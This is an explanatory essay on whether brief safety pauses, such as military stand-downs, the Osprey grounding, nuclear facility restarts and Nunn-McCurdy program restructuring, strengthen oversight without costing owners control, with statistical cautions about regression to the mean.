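# Can institutions pause work briefly to restructure oversight without losing control of their programs?

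## What is a brief pause, and how can one tell whether it worked?

A pause is a halt to some or all of a program's work that those ordering it say is temporary. Armed forces pause flying after a run of crashes, aviation authorities ground a type of aircraft while engineers look for a fault, and laboratories stop experiments after a dangerous release. Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers have paused parts of their work, and there are proposals for a wider halt to work on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached. Those who order a pause often promise to use the time to repair oversight. The pause may lead to new rules and inspectors, or only to delay, and the institution may be unable to restart the program on its own terms.

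### Kinds of halt

A stand-down is a short pause, usually of hours to weeks, that a commander or manager orders so that staff can review safety. A grounding is an order by an aviation authority or an armed service not to fly a type of aircraft, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration's order against the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. A moratorium covers many organisations at once, by agreement or by order. It is harder to run than a stand-down because someone has to check that every participant has stopped, and because organisations outside the agreement can carry on.

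Program restructuring means changing a program's goals, contracts, budget, schedule or management without ending the program. Managers can restructure while work continues or while it is halted. Pacing, a term from the debate on AI, means slowing advances in capabilities without stopping development.

In a cancellation, the owner ends the program, releases its people and money, and sets no terms for restarting it. A halt that officials call temporary will have most of the same effects if nobody has said what would allow work to resume and nobody is paying the specialists to wait.

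### The five parts of a pause

Any pause has a trigger, an authority that orders it, a scope, some work that fills the time, and a restart condition.

The trigger is the event or measurement that leads to the halt, such as an accident, a near miss, a cost overrun or a failed test. It also influences the review that follows. *Driven to Distraction*, a study of how organisations learn from failure, hypothesises that failures blamed on human error draw so much attention that such errors become rarer while failures from other causes become more common. If so, a stand-down after a pilot's mistake could let a maintenance problem grow.

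The authority that orders a pause may be the program's own management, a parent department or an outside regulator. Which one it is matters most when someone has to decide whether to restart. The US Department of Energy owns nuclear sites that contractors operate, and its *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2 Nuclear Facilities* (2026) specifies who approves a restart. If a department official shut a facility down for safety reasons, the department must approve the restart. If the facility merely stood idle for more than 24 months, or underwent a major modification, the contractor's own senior official can approve it. Who approves the restart therefore depends more on the reason for the halt than on its length. An earlier edition, since cancelled, required the official approving the restart to be at a level matching that of the official who had ordered the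 shutdown (Department of Energy, 2003).

The scope of a pause determines which activities stop and which continue. The department stops "program work", meaning work that serves the facility's mission. Staff may still keep the plant safe and correct faults that prevent a restart, and the same program work may continue in another part of the facility. A narrow scope keeps people in practice and limits the cost, but it also lets people avoid the halt if they can move the dangerous activity somewhere the order does not cover.

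During the halt, staff may investigate, rewrite procedures, retrain, install equipment or hire inspectors. This work takes longer to do than to check. A readiness review under the Department of Energy rules normally lasts three weeks: one for documents, one on site for interviews and demonstrations, and one for the report. But the contractor should give notice 90 days before the review starts, and must by then have completed a list of prerequisites, such as engineering reviews, training and integrated tests, or have approved measures to cover the gaps. A pause of a few weeks at such a facility is therefore long enough for the review but leaves hardly any time to make the changes being reviewed.

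The restart condition is what the program must show, and to whom, before work resumes. The leader of the department's review team cannot have direct responsibility for the facility under review, and team members who disagree with the conclusion can record a minority opinion. Reviewers sort the faults they find into pre-start findings, which the contractor must fix before work resumes, and post-start findings, for which an approved plan of correction is enough. The department's reviewers also examine its own field staff and oversight systems, so the overseer has to be ready as well as the operator. A calendar date is a much weaker condition, because an operator who must only let 60 days pass can meet it by waiting.

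### Two tests

The first test of a pause is whether an oversight structure existed afterwards and was still working some years later. An oversight structure is a body, rule or procedure with the authority, staff and money to check the work and stop it again. A report on lessons learned fails this test, as does an office without a budget or a committee that can only advise. An AI company might take on embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with access like an employee's. They would count if somebody had the power to stop work based on their findings.

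The test covers the years after a restart because oversight can shrink without anyone abolishing it, and a check made only on the day of restart would miss such changes. The Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) applied to three hazard categories of nuclear facility, while the edition that replaced it in August 2026 applies to two. This may be sensible, since the dropped category is the least hazardous.

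The second test is whether the owner, the institution that funds the program and answers for it, kept control of the budget, the staff, the schedule and the decision to restart. When an outside regulator orders the halt, the owner gives up the restart decision on the first day, by design. The test is then whether the owner knew the terms for regaining that decision and whether it kept control of the budget, staff and schedule.

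An owner can lose control of a paused program in three ways. The program may end without anyone deciding to cancel it, because funds lapse or key people leave. Work may continue outside the owner's direction, for instance when a contractor carries it on under another label. Or everyone may observe the halt while rivals advance through work it did not cover, so that the program matters less when it resumes. Secure funding guards against an unplanned end and inspection against unauthorized work, but neither addresses rivals' work outside the scope of the pause.

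A pause can pass one test and fail the other. It might strengthen the inspectorate but end the program, or it might leave the owner in full control but oversight no better than before.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Neither test uses accident counts, although most safety pauses are meant to reduce accidents. People call pauses after unusually bad periods, which tend to be followed by ordinary ones whatever anyone does. Because of this regression to the mean, a drop in accidents after a pause doesn't by itself show that the pause worked.

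Suppose an air force has accidents at random, averaging two a month, and its commander orders a stand-down after any month with five or more. If the accidents are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly *k* accidents in a month as P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!.

1. The chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 accidents are 0.135, 0.271, 0.271, 0.180 and 0.090, which add up to 0.947.
2. The chance of five or more is therefore 1 − 0.947 = 0.053, or about one month in 19.
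3. To find the average in those bad months, add up k × P(k) for every k from five upwards. Since k × P(k) = 2 × P(k − 1), the sum equals twice the chance of four or more accidents: 2 × 0.143 = 0.286. Dividing by the chance of a bad month (0.0527 before rounding) gives 5.4 accidents.
4. The next month is an ordinary draw with an average of 2. The expected fall is (5.4 − 2) / 5.4, or about 63%.

The stand-down had no effect in this example, but the commander can still report that accidents fell by almost two-thirds. The same calculation shows what the commander would see if the stand-down had helped or done harm.

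| Real effect of the stand-down on the accident rate | Expected accidents in the next month | Apparent fall from the bad month |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by a quarter | 1.5 | 72% |
| None | 2 | 63% |
| Raises it by half | 3 | 45% |
| Doubles it | 4 | 26% |

Even a stand-down that doubled the danger would seem to have helped. But real accident rates do not stay constant. If conditions had really worsened before the halt, part of the high count would persist and the natural fall would be smaller, so 63% cannot be subtracted from real figures as a standard correction.

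Measuring against the long-run average instead of the bad month removes most of the illusion, but the commander would need almost three years of records. Over *n* months the expected count is 2n, with a standard deviation of √(2n). A true cut of a quarter prevents n/2 accidents, which does not reach two standard deviations until n = 32. Aircraft, crews and missions would all change in that time. The most serious accidents are much rarer than two a month. GAO's *Military Aircraft Safety* reports that, according to statisticians in the US armed services, the low number of such accidents made it hard to link accident rates to any other variable.

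It is better to compare units that stood down with units that had an equally bad month and did not. Without such a comparison, even elaborate statistics can mislead. Many studies of learning from failure estimate how an organisation's chance of failure depends on its total past successes and total past failures. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, applied this method to simulated data with 1,000 attempts, a constant 1% chance of failure and no learning. In their published example, each past failure appeared to lower the chance of another by about three percentage points, a statistically significant result. This happens because each run of successes ends in a failure, so failure seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, and the estimated effect of past failures shifts in the opposite direction to compensate. When Bennett and Snyder applied an improved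 method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure.

### Why a pause might help

One reason to expect a pause to help is that managers have limited attention, and a halt takes production off their agenda for a while. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) develops a theory from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and tests it on drug companies. According to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016), 48 of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004, such as a safety withdrawal or a new boxed warning. Afterwards they filed far fewer patent applications, did more drug testing and published more on new clinical trials. They later grew less cautious, and their neglect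 of safety led to new errors. The researchers attributed the forgetting to staff turnover, complacency after a period without errors, reorganisation, investors and new executives.

Patents and trial papers are indirect signs of what managers care about, and the companies were reacting to an error, not to an ordered halt. The pattern is still relevant to using a pause, because concern for safety peaks just after the failure. That is the time to write safety into budgets and rules that will outlast the concern. In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, a later theoretical model of the same cycle, the delay before an organisation responds is also a major influence on how well it learns.

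The history of space launches offers more direct support. Madsen and Desai (2010) concluded that launch organisations learned more from failures than from successes and retained the lessons longer, though Bennett and Snyder question the method used in this and other studies. In *Take Your Time?*, Desai and Madsen (2022) used data on every orbital launch from 1957 to 2017 to study how the interval between launches affects learning. Launching again quickly was generally better, but a slower pace helped when a launch was novel or complex, or followed a recent failure. This is about as close as the research comes to endorsing a brief pause, and it gives no reason to slow down routine work that is going well.

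A halt also brings out information. Staff who have no time to report problems, or fear the consequences, may speak up when a commander sets aside a day for it. US Air Force units did so in 2018, raising concerns about stress and the pace of operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Safety First*. Investigators can also open up equipment that is normally in use.

The last benefit is bargaining power. An operator with idle equipment loses money every day, and the authority that ordered the halt can end the loss by permitting a restart. It can therefore ask for things that the operator refused while work was running. Most of this leverage disappears at restart, so the authority will have to use other means to get any fixes it classes as post-start rather than pre-start findings. A halt can also put pressure on the authority. Armed services need their aircraft and airlines need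 their seats, so the longer the halt lasts, the more people will demand that the authority give way.

### Why a pause might do harm

People who stop working lose practice. The National Commission on Military Aviation Safety's *Report to the President and the Congress of the United States* (2020) describes flying as a perishable skill and warns that money restored late in the year cannot make up for months of too little flying. Baumann's *Analysis of Navy Hornet Squadron Mishap Costs* (2017) examined 15 years of records from US Navy fighter squadrons and found higher mishap rates in periods of low flying. It does not claim that less flying caused the higher rates. Squadrons receive more flying hours as a deployment approaches, and at that stage they may differ from other squadrons in ways other than practice.

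Ambulance crews allow a closer measurement, because researchers can follow each paramedic. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) used Mississippi records to estimate that an ambulance company kept about 70% of its accumulated experience from one quarter to the next, which would leave about 24% after a year. Departures of experienced staff accounted for about 62% of the loss, and fading skill for the rest. Each day since a paramedic's last run added about 0.07% to the time needed for the next one, so a month away would add about 2%. If other work is similar, a pause of a few weeks does little damage through lost practice, and resignations are the greater danger. Other economists doubt that organisations forget so fast. Morris Kleiner and two co-authors argue in the Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* that fuller models of production explain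 much of the apparent forgetting in earlier studies.

The 2018–2019 US government shutdown provides evidence, with a proper comparison group, on whether a halt drives people out. Part of the federal government closed for 35 days because its funding had lapsed, while agencies whose funding had already passed stayed open. Lee's *Employee Turnover Effects of the 2018–2019 United States Federal Government Shutdown* reports that the closure raised departures by 0.53 percentage points relative to the open agencies, a 19% increase on the average rate of 2.81%. The effect was stronger among employees with less than ten years of service. The comparison assumes that departures in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The closure was also harsher than most safety pauses, since staff went unpaid until it ended. Continuing to pay staff removes that grievance, but not their doubts about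 the program's future.

The way work is organised can reduce the loss when staff leave, partly because knowledge held in procedures remains. In *When does employee turnover matter?*, Hong (2025) studied information technology projects at 94 federal agencies and found that turnover caused less delay where a chief information officer held central authority and where tasks were standardised.

The remaining hazard is the restart. Chemical engineers have studied restarts longer than anyone else. *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021), an alert from the US Environmental Protection Agency, identifies start-up as a particularly vulnerable time. *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a bulletin of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists the reasons, most of which also apply outside chemistry: inexact instructions, operators with little experience of starting up, valves in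 the wrong position, new or modified equipment, tired crews and pressure to resume production.

The size of the added danger during start-up is less certain than the literature suggests. *Be Smart*, AIChE's guide to reopening plants after the COVID-19 shutdowns, repeats the usual figure that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation. *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns*, a digest from the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, traces that figure to a 1992 survey of large property losses. Of 38 major incidents it had investigated since 1998, the Chemical Safety Board (2005) attributed three to the start-up of continuous processes. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170.

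Two cases in the Chemical Safety Board digest resemble a program that stops in order to improve. In 2008 Bayer CropScience restarted a pesticide unit in West Virginia after a long outage to install a new control system and a new pressure vessel, which brought new hazards of their own. The company had not put the control system through its standard pre-startup safety review, nobody had tested and calibrated the equipment, and the operators lacked adequate training on the new controls. The vessel exploded and killed two people. At a First Chemical plant in Mississippi in 2002, a distillation column had been out of service for five weeks. Staff believed they had isolated it, but steam leaking through valves kept heating the 1,200 gallons of chemical left inside until the column exploded.

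The Department of Energy rules treat restart as a stage with its own risks. Where a startup plan applies, it must provide for graded operations and testing after work resumes to confirm that operators, procedures and equipment perform properly, along with any extra restrictions and oversight during that period.

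## Do short military stand-downs make units safer?

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Two months earlier, seven sailors had died when another destroyer, USS Fitzgerald, collided with a container ship off Japan. Admiral John Richardson, then head of the US Navy, told every fleet to hold an "operational pause" of a day or two. His deputy, Admiral Bill Moran, ordered a slower inquiry at the same time. In a memorandum the Navy published, Moran cited two more accidents in the region that year, a grounding and a collision with a fishing boat, and asked for a review of ten years of surface operations. The results of this inquiry are easily mistaken for effects of the pause.

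### The Navy's pause of 2017 and the reviews that followed

During the pause, crews reviewed operational fundamentals, risk management and the routine of planning, briefing, carrying out and debriefing each task. They also sent comments up the chain of command. Admiral Phil Davidson, the commander of US Fleet Forces, replied five weeks later, long after the ships had gone back to work, in guidance that USNI News published as *Document* (2017). He thanked commanders for their candid assessments and asked them to think about best practices in three areas.

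Changes to rules and commands came from the inquiries. Davidson led the first, the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), which was published about ten weeks after the McCain collision and made 58 recommendations. It concluded that rising operational demands had led commanders to "rationalize declining standards". The Secretary of the Navy also ordered an independent Strategic Readiness Review, published in December. It covered budgets, accountability, the pace of operations and culture, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Releases High-Level Readiness Review* (2017). Defense Daily reported that the review's members traced part of the decline to a decision to let the operating fleet certify its own ships. The fleet had sacrificed training to meet short-term needs. The reviewers also told military and civilian leaders to accept a smaller naval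 presence worldwide unless Congress paid for more.

The Navy cancelled the waivers that had let ships based in Japan sail with expired certifications. It also created a new command, Naval Surface Group Western Pacific, to oversee their training and certification, so that the officers who needed ships at sea no longer decided alone whether those ships were ready. In 2018 Congress limited a ship's stay at an overseas base to ten years. These changes count here as oversight structures, and none of them required the fleet to stop. Dunn, a retired vice admiral and naval aviator, complained that the reviewers had ignored decades of lessons from naval aviation.

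The Navy improved most in training. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, credited it with significant progress in ensuring that crews met training standards before deploying. But the Navy had completed only 30% of ship maintenance on time since fiscal year 2012. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that the Navy had applied its 2017 fatigue policy unevenly. Only 14% of officers were getting adequate sleep, and the Navy routinely assigned ships fewer people than its own workload studies showed they needed.

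GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) reports that by September 2023 the Navy had carried out four of the eight recommendations GAO made in 2021, and that many ships were still short of crew. Navy averages from that time, published by HSToday, show that sailors had 6.26 hours a day available for sleep and slept for 5.25, against a standard of at least 7.5 hours available. The Navy's surface command replied in a statement to Military Times (2023) that the average ship had 14 more sailors than in the summer of 2017. It is hard to say how much that reduced the shortage, because GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2024) found that the Navy's crewing data were not reliable enough.

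The number of serious accidents at sea did not stay low. The US services rate an accident as Class A if it causes a death or permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft, or costs more than a threshold that is now $2.5 million. The Naval Safety Command (2026) counts 12 such accidents on surface ships in the four fiscal years after the collisions, 20 in the next four, and another seven from then until 11 August 2026. The category includes more than collisions, so the increase doesn't prove that seamanship has worsened again, but it makes it hard to argue that the reforms, let alone the pause, permanently reduced serious accidents.

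### Four aviation stand-downs

Each of the aviation stand-downs of 2022 to 2024 followed a cluster of crashes. In June 2022 the Navy and Marine Corps lost three aircraft in about a week and a half, and two of the crashes were fatal. The Navy then held a one-day pause. LexLeader's *Aircraft ‘Safety Pause’ Ordered by Navy* reports that all non-deployed units reviewed risk management and trained in handling threats and errors.

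In spring 2023, two pairs of Army helicopters collided within a month, in Kentucky and Alaska, killing 12 soldiers. The Army grounded aircrews, except for critical missions, until they completed a day of safety training. That September, the Marine Corps lost its third aircraft in under four weeks. The first two crashes had killed four Marines. The Corps gave its squadrons two days to review safe flying, maintenance and ground procedures.

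The Army acted again in April 2024, after further deaths in Apache and Lakota helicopters, which Army Times' *US Army faces uphill battle to fix aviation mishap crisis* describes. In this "stand-up," as the Army called it, units kept flying, but aviators and maintainers took four to six hours of extra training. It was the most specific of the four, with power management and loss of tail rotor effectiveness as key subjects. In five accidents over two years, an Apache at low speed and high power had swung to the right without the pilot commanding it. According to the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center's *FY24 Aviation Annual Assessment* (2025), flight recorders showed that none of the crews had pushed the left pedal all the way down to stop the swing.

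The Marine Corps had already ordered one-day aviation pauses in August 2016 and August 2017, and the U.S. Navy had stood down its non-deployed aviation units in October 2020 after two crashes in four days. Including the later ones, naval aviation held five stand-downs in about seven years.

### What happened to accident rates

The table shows the number of Class A flight accidents in crewed aircraft, with the rate per 100,000 flight hours in brackets. The accident counts come from the Naval Safety Command and run to 11 August 2026. Rates with two decimal places are the command's own. The others are estimates based on each year's accidents and the ten-year average of flying hours, and could be off by about a tenth.

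| Fiscal year | Navy | Marine Corps | Stand-down in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7 (0.9) | 8 (3.5) | Marine Corps, August |
| 2017 | 9 (1.1) | 10 (4.4) | Marine Corps, August |
| 2018 | 7 (0.9) | 5 (2.2) | – |
| 2019 | 5 (0.6) | 7 (3.1) | – |
| 2020 | 9 (1.1) | 2 (0.9) | – |
| 2021 | 9 (1.1) | 0 (0) | Navy, October 2020 |
| 2022 | 10 (1.2) | 6 (2.6) | Navy, June |
| 2023 | 7 (0.9) | 5 (2.2) | Marine Corps, September |
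| 2024 | 8 (1.0) | 1 (0.4) | – |
| 2025 | 11 (1.46) | 3 (1.40) | – |
| 2026, to 11 August | 8 (1.29) | 4 (2.34) | – |
| Average, 2016–2025 | 8.2 (1.00) | 4.7 (2.06) | |

The Marine Corps pauses of August 2016 and September 2023 are not good evidence about whether pauses make units safer. Accidents fell from five to one in the year after the 2023 pause. The 2016 pause came at almost the same point in the fiscal year, and the next year was the worst in the table. Marine accident numbers varied more than chance alone would usually produce, so something probably changed over the decade, but the largest fall came between 2019 and 2021, well away from any Marine pause in the table.

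Navy accident counts varied less from year to year between 2016 and 2025 than would be expected by chance. If accidents happened at random at a constant average of 8.2 a year, the variance of the yearly counts would also be about 8.2, but it was 3.1. Chance could easily account for both the fall from ten accidents to seven after the June 2022 stand-down and the rise to 11 in 2025.

The Army's record is mixed. In fiscal 2022 it had four Class A flight accidents, a record low rate of 0.50 per 100,000 flight hours. In 2023, the year of its first stand-down, it had nine and the rate doubled. In 2024 it had 15, and the rate of 1.90 was the worst since 2007. After the April 2024 stand-up, the rate for the rest of the year was 0.86, which the U.S. Army Combat Readiness Center presented as good news.

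At that year's pace of flying, a rate of 0.86 means about three accidents in five months, as does the Army's 2019 to 2023 average of 0.84. Accidents therefore returned to their usual level, as we would expect from regression to the mean even without a stand-up. The stand-up might still have reduced accidents if the underlying danger had grown. There is some reason to think it had, because the average active-duty Army aviator had about 300 fewer flight hours in 2023 than in 2013.

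The Air Force, which took no part in the Army's stand-up, also had a bad 2024, with its highest rate of flight accidents in a decade. In 2025 it recorded its fewest Class A accidents in ten years, while the Army equalled its own ten-year low. These figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, which counts 54 Class A aviation accidents across the services in 2024 and 39 in 2025. The Army and Air Force fly different aircraft on different missions, so the comparison is weak, but it provides no evidence that the stand-up caused the Army's recovery.

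Early reports can make a cluster of accidents look worse than it was. In spring 2024 officials were quoting an Army accident rate of 3.22, but the year ended at 1.90. The Naval Safety Command (2025) first counted 14 Class A Navy aviation accidents in fiscal 2025, including those on the ground, up from eight the year before. By August 2026 its figures were 12 for fiscal 2025 and nine for the year before. While the higher numbers were in the news, the naval blogger CDR Salamander noted in *Time for an Aviation Safety Stand Down?* that the 2025 flight accident rate was only just above the upper limit of the command's confidence interval. CDR Salamander suggested checking whether particular aircraft types had a problem before treating the whole service as unsafe.

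The choice of starting year matters as well. PBS's *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* (2025) reports that the rate of severe accidents rose 55% between fiscal 2020 and 2024 and that the Marine Corps rate nearly tripled. The Associated Press calculated both changes from Pentagon data given to Congress. The Naval Safety Command now lists two Marine Class A flight accidents for 2020 and one for 2024. The two sets of figures evidently count different things, and reclassifying a single accident can reverse a trend when the numbers are this small.

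### The Osprey grounding

The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy stopped flying the V-22 Osprey for longer, and they had a mechanical fault to find. The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its engines and rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. On 29 November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed into the sea half a mile off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard.

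A gear had broken up inside one of the proprotor gearboxes, which carry engine power to the rotors. *Flawed metal & failed communication* (Head, 2024) traced the failure to a persistent problem in manufacturing the steel. The crew had also continued the flight despite repeated warnings of metal chips in the gearbox. *Deadly Delay* (Aerossurance, 2024), a review of the accident board's report, suggests that low awareness of the risk and a commitment to finishing the flight influenced their decisions. The crew had reason to underestimate the danger, because the program office, according to GAO's testimony to Congress in *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), had not passed on the findings of its earlier risk assessments of the gearbox.

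The services grounded the whole Osprey fleet on 6 December 2023 and lifted the order on 8 March 2024. They had no new gearbox to install, so they relied on extra maintenance checks, revised emergency procedures and a rule that kept most flights within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield. In Japan, Ospreys at first flew only near their bases (Yamaguchi, 2024, *US, Japanese forces to resume Osprey flights in Japan after crash*). Air Force Special Operations Command brought its aircraft back so gradually that in September it was still weeks away from deploying them (Losey, 2024, *Air Force to deploy Ospreys in weeks as post-crash groundings lift*). In December 2024 the services paused flights again for about two weeks, after another Osprey landed safely with signs of weakened metal in its gearbox.

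The commander of a Marine unit in the Pacific said the unit could still carry out its missions during the three months without Ospreys, but with more difficulty (Loewenson, 2024, *How the Osprey grounding affected a Marine unit in the Indo-Pacific*).

Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which manages the program, had ordered the main safety review before the grounding. It did so in September 2023, after three accidents had killed 12 people and two months before the crash. NAVAIR published the results on 12 December 2025, 21 months after the fleet resumed flying. The reviewers wrote that risks were "often identified but not actively worked to closure", as quoted by The Air Current. Newsday reported that catastrophic risks on the Osprey had gone unresolved for more than ten years on average, compared with six for other naval aircraft. NAVAIR still reaffirmed that the Osprey was airworthy under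 the controls in place.

GAO released its own review, *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), the same day. It lists 34 known risks in the aircraft's systems that the program had not fully dealt with. Six were general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years.

Osprey maintainers lacked skills or time, and pilots were moving through training faster than before. Units had listed such problems among their top safety concerns, but the program office had ruled them out of scope because the individual services are responsible for personnel and training. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Department of Defense set up an oversight structure with clear responsibility for resolving known risks. The department agreed, but in July 2026 that recommendation and GAO's other four were still open.

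GAO also found that serious accidents had become more frequent. From fiscal 2015–2022 to fiscal 2023–2024, the Marine Corps rate rose from 8.58 to 13.93 per 100,000 flight hours, and the Air Force rate rose from 50.58 to 88.74. These rates include Class B accidents, which cost at least $600,000, so they are not comparable with the Class A rates in the table. They also cannot show whether the grounding improved safety, because fiscal 2023–2024 includes the months before the grounding, the grounding itself and the restricted flying afterwards.

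*Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (Laird, 2025) objected that the Osprey's long-run record is close to the middle for US military aircraft. It blamed rising accident rates in many fleets on underfunding, lost training and strained maintenance. Laird's view of the causes is closer to GAO's than the title suggests. Of the 242 causes the services recorded for serious Osprey accidents, 138 were human error during operations and 73 were equipment failures.

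The permanent repair will take far longer than the grounding. The program manager told Defense One (2025) that the new gears use steel melted three times, which should cut the impurities that weaken it by about 90%. Officials had expected to lift the flight restrictions in mid-2025, but they moved the date to 2026 after deciding to replace the gearboxes. Breaking Defense (2025) reported a goal of an "unrestricted" operational fleet by the end of that year.

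Crews fitted the first new Osprey gearboxes in January 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with Every Planned V-22 Fix* (2026). The next month, a Marine general told Congress that every Osprey would have them by 2027. NAVAIR's reviewers had given a date of 2033 and said a redesign of a related part, the input quill assembly, would follow by 2034 (Southern Maryland Chronicle, 2025).

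The later date is easier to believe. The services own 429 Ospreys with two proprotor gearboxes each, or 858 gearboxes in all. The makers were delivering 12 a month, a rate at which the full set would take about six years. Shephard's *USMC advances MV-22B Osprey safety and reliability upgrades* also gives January 2033 for the Marine fleet, which the Corps plans to fly until 2055. The Navy is also buying sensors that detect gearbox trouble from vibration, and Shephard's *V-22 Osprey safety upgrade moves towards wider fleet installation* reports the purchase of 73 more sets.

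The military never lost control of the Osprey program. It ordered the halt, set the terms for restarting and kept the budget. But it resumed flights without a body responsible for resolving old safety risks. NAVAIR began a new system of safety oversight in 2024, but it didn't cover the Air Force's Ospreys or staffing and training problems. By February 2026 the services had added a joint leadership forum. At a hearing that month, Representative Joe Courtney suggested writing some of the recommendations into law, as Congress had done after the ship collisions.

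The program had used a narrower halt in February 2023. NAVAIR announced a limit on the service hours of input quill assemblies, and any Osprey over the limit faced flight restrictions until mechanics replaced the part. The rest of the fleet kept flying. The order could tie the end of the restrictions to a repair because replacement parts existed. In March 2024, waiting for the equivalent repair would have meant grounding the fleet for years.

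### Commanders and critics

Commanders value stand-downs for their speed. A stand-down can get every crew to study a hazard within days or weeks, as with the Army's pedal training, while a new gearbox takes years and adding sailors takes several budget cycles. Commanders also say that a halt gets people's attention and gives them permission to report problems. After the Air Force's one-day review in 2018, a wing commander in Japan told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the review had been so informative that the wing would repeat it every quarter. A transport squadron in Hawaii began adding a fourth pilot to its 24-hour missions when it could.

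Those were local decisions. The Air Force had ordered the review without planning any follow-up, and did not require its wings to report their findings or the changes they would make. Six months later it still had no service-wide plan. By then the Secretary of Defense had told it to get 80% of its fighters ready for missions, up from about half, which added to the pressure that crews had just complained about.

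Critics think this is the usual outcome. In *Safety Standdowns Aren't Working*, Forsling (2016) called that year's Marine pause "window dressing". Forsling had run a squadron's safety program, with simulator scenarios and small discussion groups, and still concluded that a day of talks could not replace hundreds of hours of realistic training. Forsling thought senior officers ordered stand-downs because they had no idea what else to do and lacked the money for more flying.

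Others want permanent checks. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute argues for giving squadron safety officers the same standing as the heads of operations and maintenance, with a path to command. An opinion piece published alongside the Army's 2024 assessment argues for routine analysis of flight recorder data. The Air Force already analyses about 22,000 flights a month. The Army developed a similar system but withdrew its funding in 2018, just before it was due to be fielded. According to the piece, that system would have revealed the Apache pilots' problem early and could have saved three helicopters. The 2024 stand-up taught crews about the problem after the crashes.

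The evidence supports the critics on staffing and maintenance. Years after the 2017 pause, GAO was still finding understaffed ships and sailors who got too little sleep, and Osprey units were still worried about maintainers and training after the grounding ended. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether a stand-down prevents crashes in the following weeks. The Navy had 28 Class A flight accidents in fiscal 2020–2022 and 26 in 2023–2025. If the June 2022 stand-down had permanently halved the risk, and nothing else had changed, the expected number in the later period would be about 14, so an effect that large is very unlikely. A cut of a quarter remains possible, because the expected number would be 21 and the actual count could easily reach 26 by chance.

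Smaller accidents would make a better test. Defense News (2018) reported an admiral's warning that the rate of Class C ground accidents in naval aviation had doubled in five years, to 20.25 per 100,000 flight hours. The admiral blamed inexperienced maintainers and reduced flying. The Navy usually flies about 800,000 hours a year, so that rate means about 160 accidents annually. A drop of a quarter would probably be detectable within a year. A service could stagger its next stand-down, choose at random which squadrons go first, and compare them with those still waiting. The comparison would cover only the weeks between the first squadron's turn and the last, but commanders expect a stand-down to do the most good in those weeks.

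## What happens when a weapons program is stopped to be restructured?

A commander can end a stand-down at will, but Congress has set stricter terms in law for the largest US weapons programs. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, when the cost per weapon rises far above plan, the Department of Defense must cancel the program or justify keeping it. A program it keeps loses its latest approval and must earn it again after restructuring. Existing contracts can continue in the meantime, so the pause mainly blocks new commitments.

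### How the Nunn-McCurdy Act works

The law tracks two kinds of unit cost: the whole program's cost divided by the number of weapons, and the purchase cost alone divided by the number bought. It compares each with the program's original baseline and its current one, which officials may have revised. Using both limits how much cost growth a revision can hide. The Congressional Research Service briefing *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives the thresholds.

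| Type of breach | Rise over current baseline | Rise over original baseline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 30% | Notice and a cost report to Congress |
| Critical | 25% | 50% | The same, plus termination unless the Secretary of Defense certifies the program |

A program can breach without wasting any money. Suppose the Air Force plans to spend $10 billion developing an aircraft and $100 million on each of 100 copies. The total is $20 billion, or $200 million per aircraft. If it then halves the order, the total falls to $15 billion but the unit cost rises 50% to $300 million, which is a critical breach. Cuts in quantity directly caused some of the breaches between 2012 and 2021.

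These are the main steps after a critical breach. The first comes from the Congressional Research Service briefing, and the others come from the US Code, in govinfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*.

1. The department notifies Congress within 45 days of the end of the quarter. If the breach comes to light mid-quarter, the 45 days run from the program office's first report of it.
2. The Secretary of Defense identifies the root cause. With the Pentagon's cost assessment office, the Secretary also estimates the cost of finishing the program unchanged, of finishing it with reasonably modified requirements, and of any reasonable alternative.
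3. The Secretary must terminate the program unless Congress receives a written certification within 60 days of the date when the program's updated cost report is due. The Secretary has to certify that the program is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the cost assessment office finds the new estimates reasonable, that the program has priority over those that will lose money to it, and that its management structure can control costs.
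4. If the program survives, the Secretary must restructure it to address the root cause and withdraw its most recent milestone approval. For a weapon in development this is usually Milestone B, the permission to begin engineering and manufacturing development.
5. Until the program wins a new approval, managers may not sign new contracts, take up options or widen existing contracts. The official who grants milestone approvals can make exceptions to let the restructuring go ahead without wasting resources, but cannot delegate that decision.

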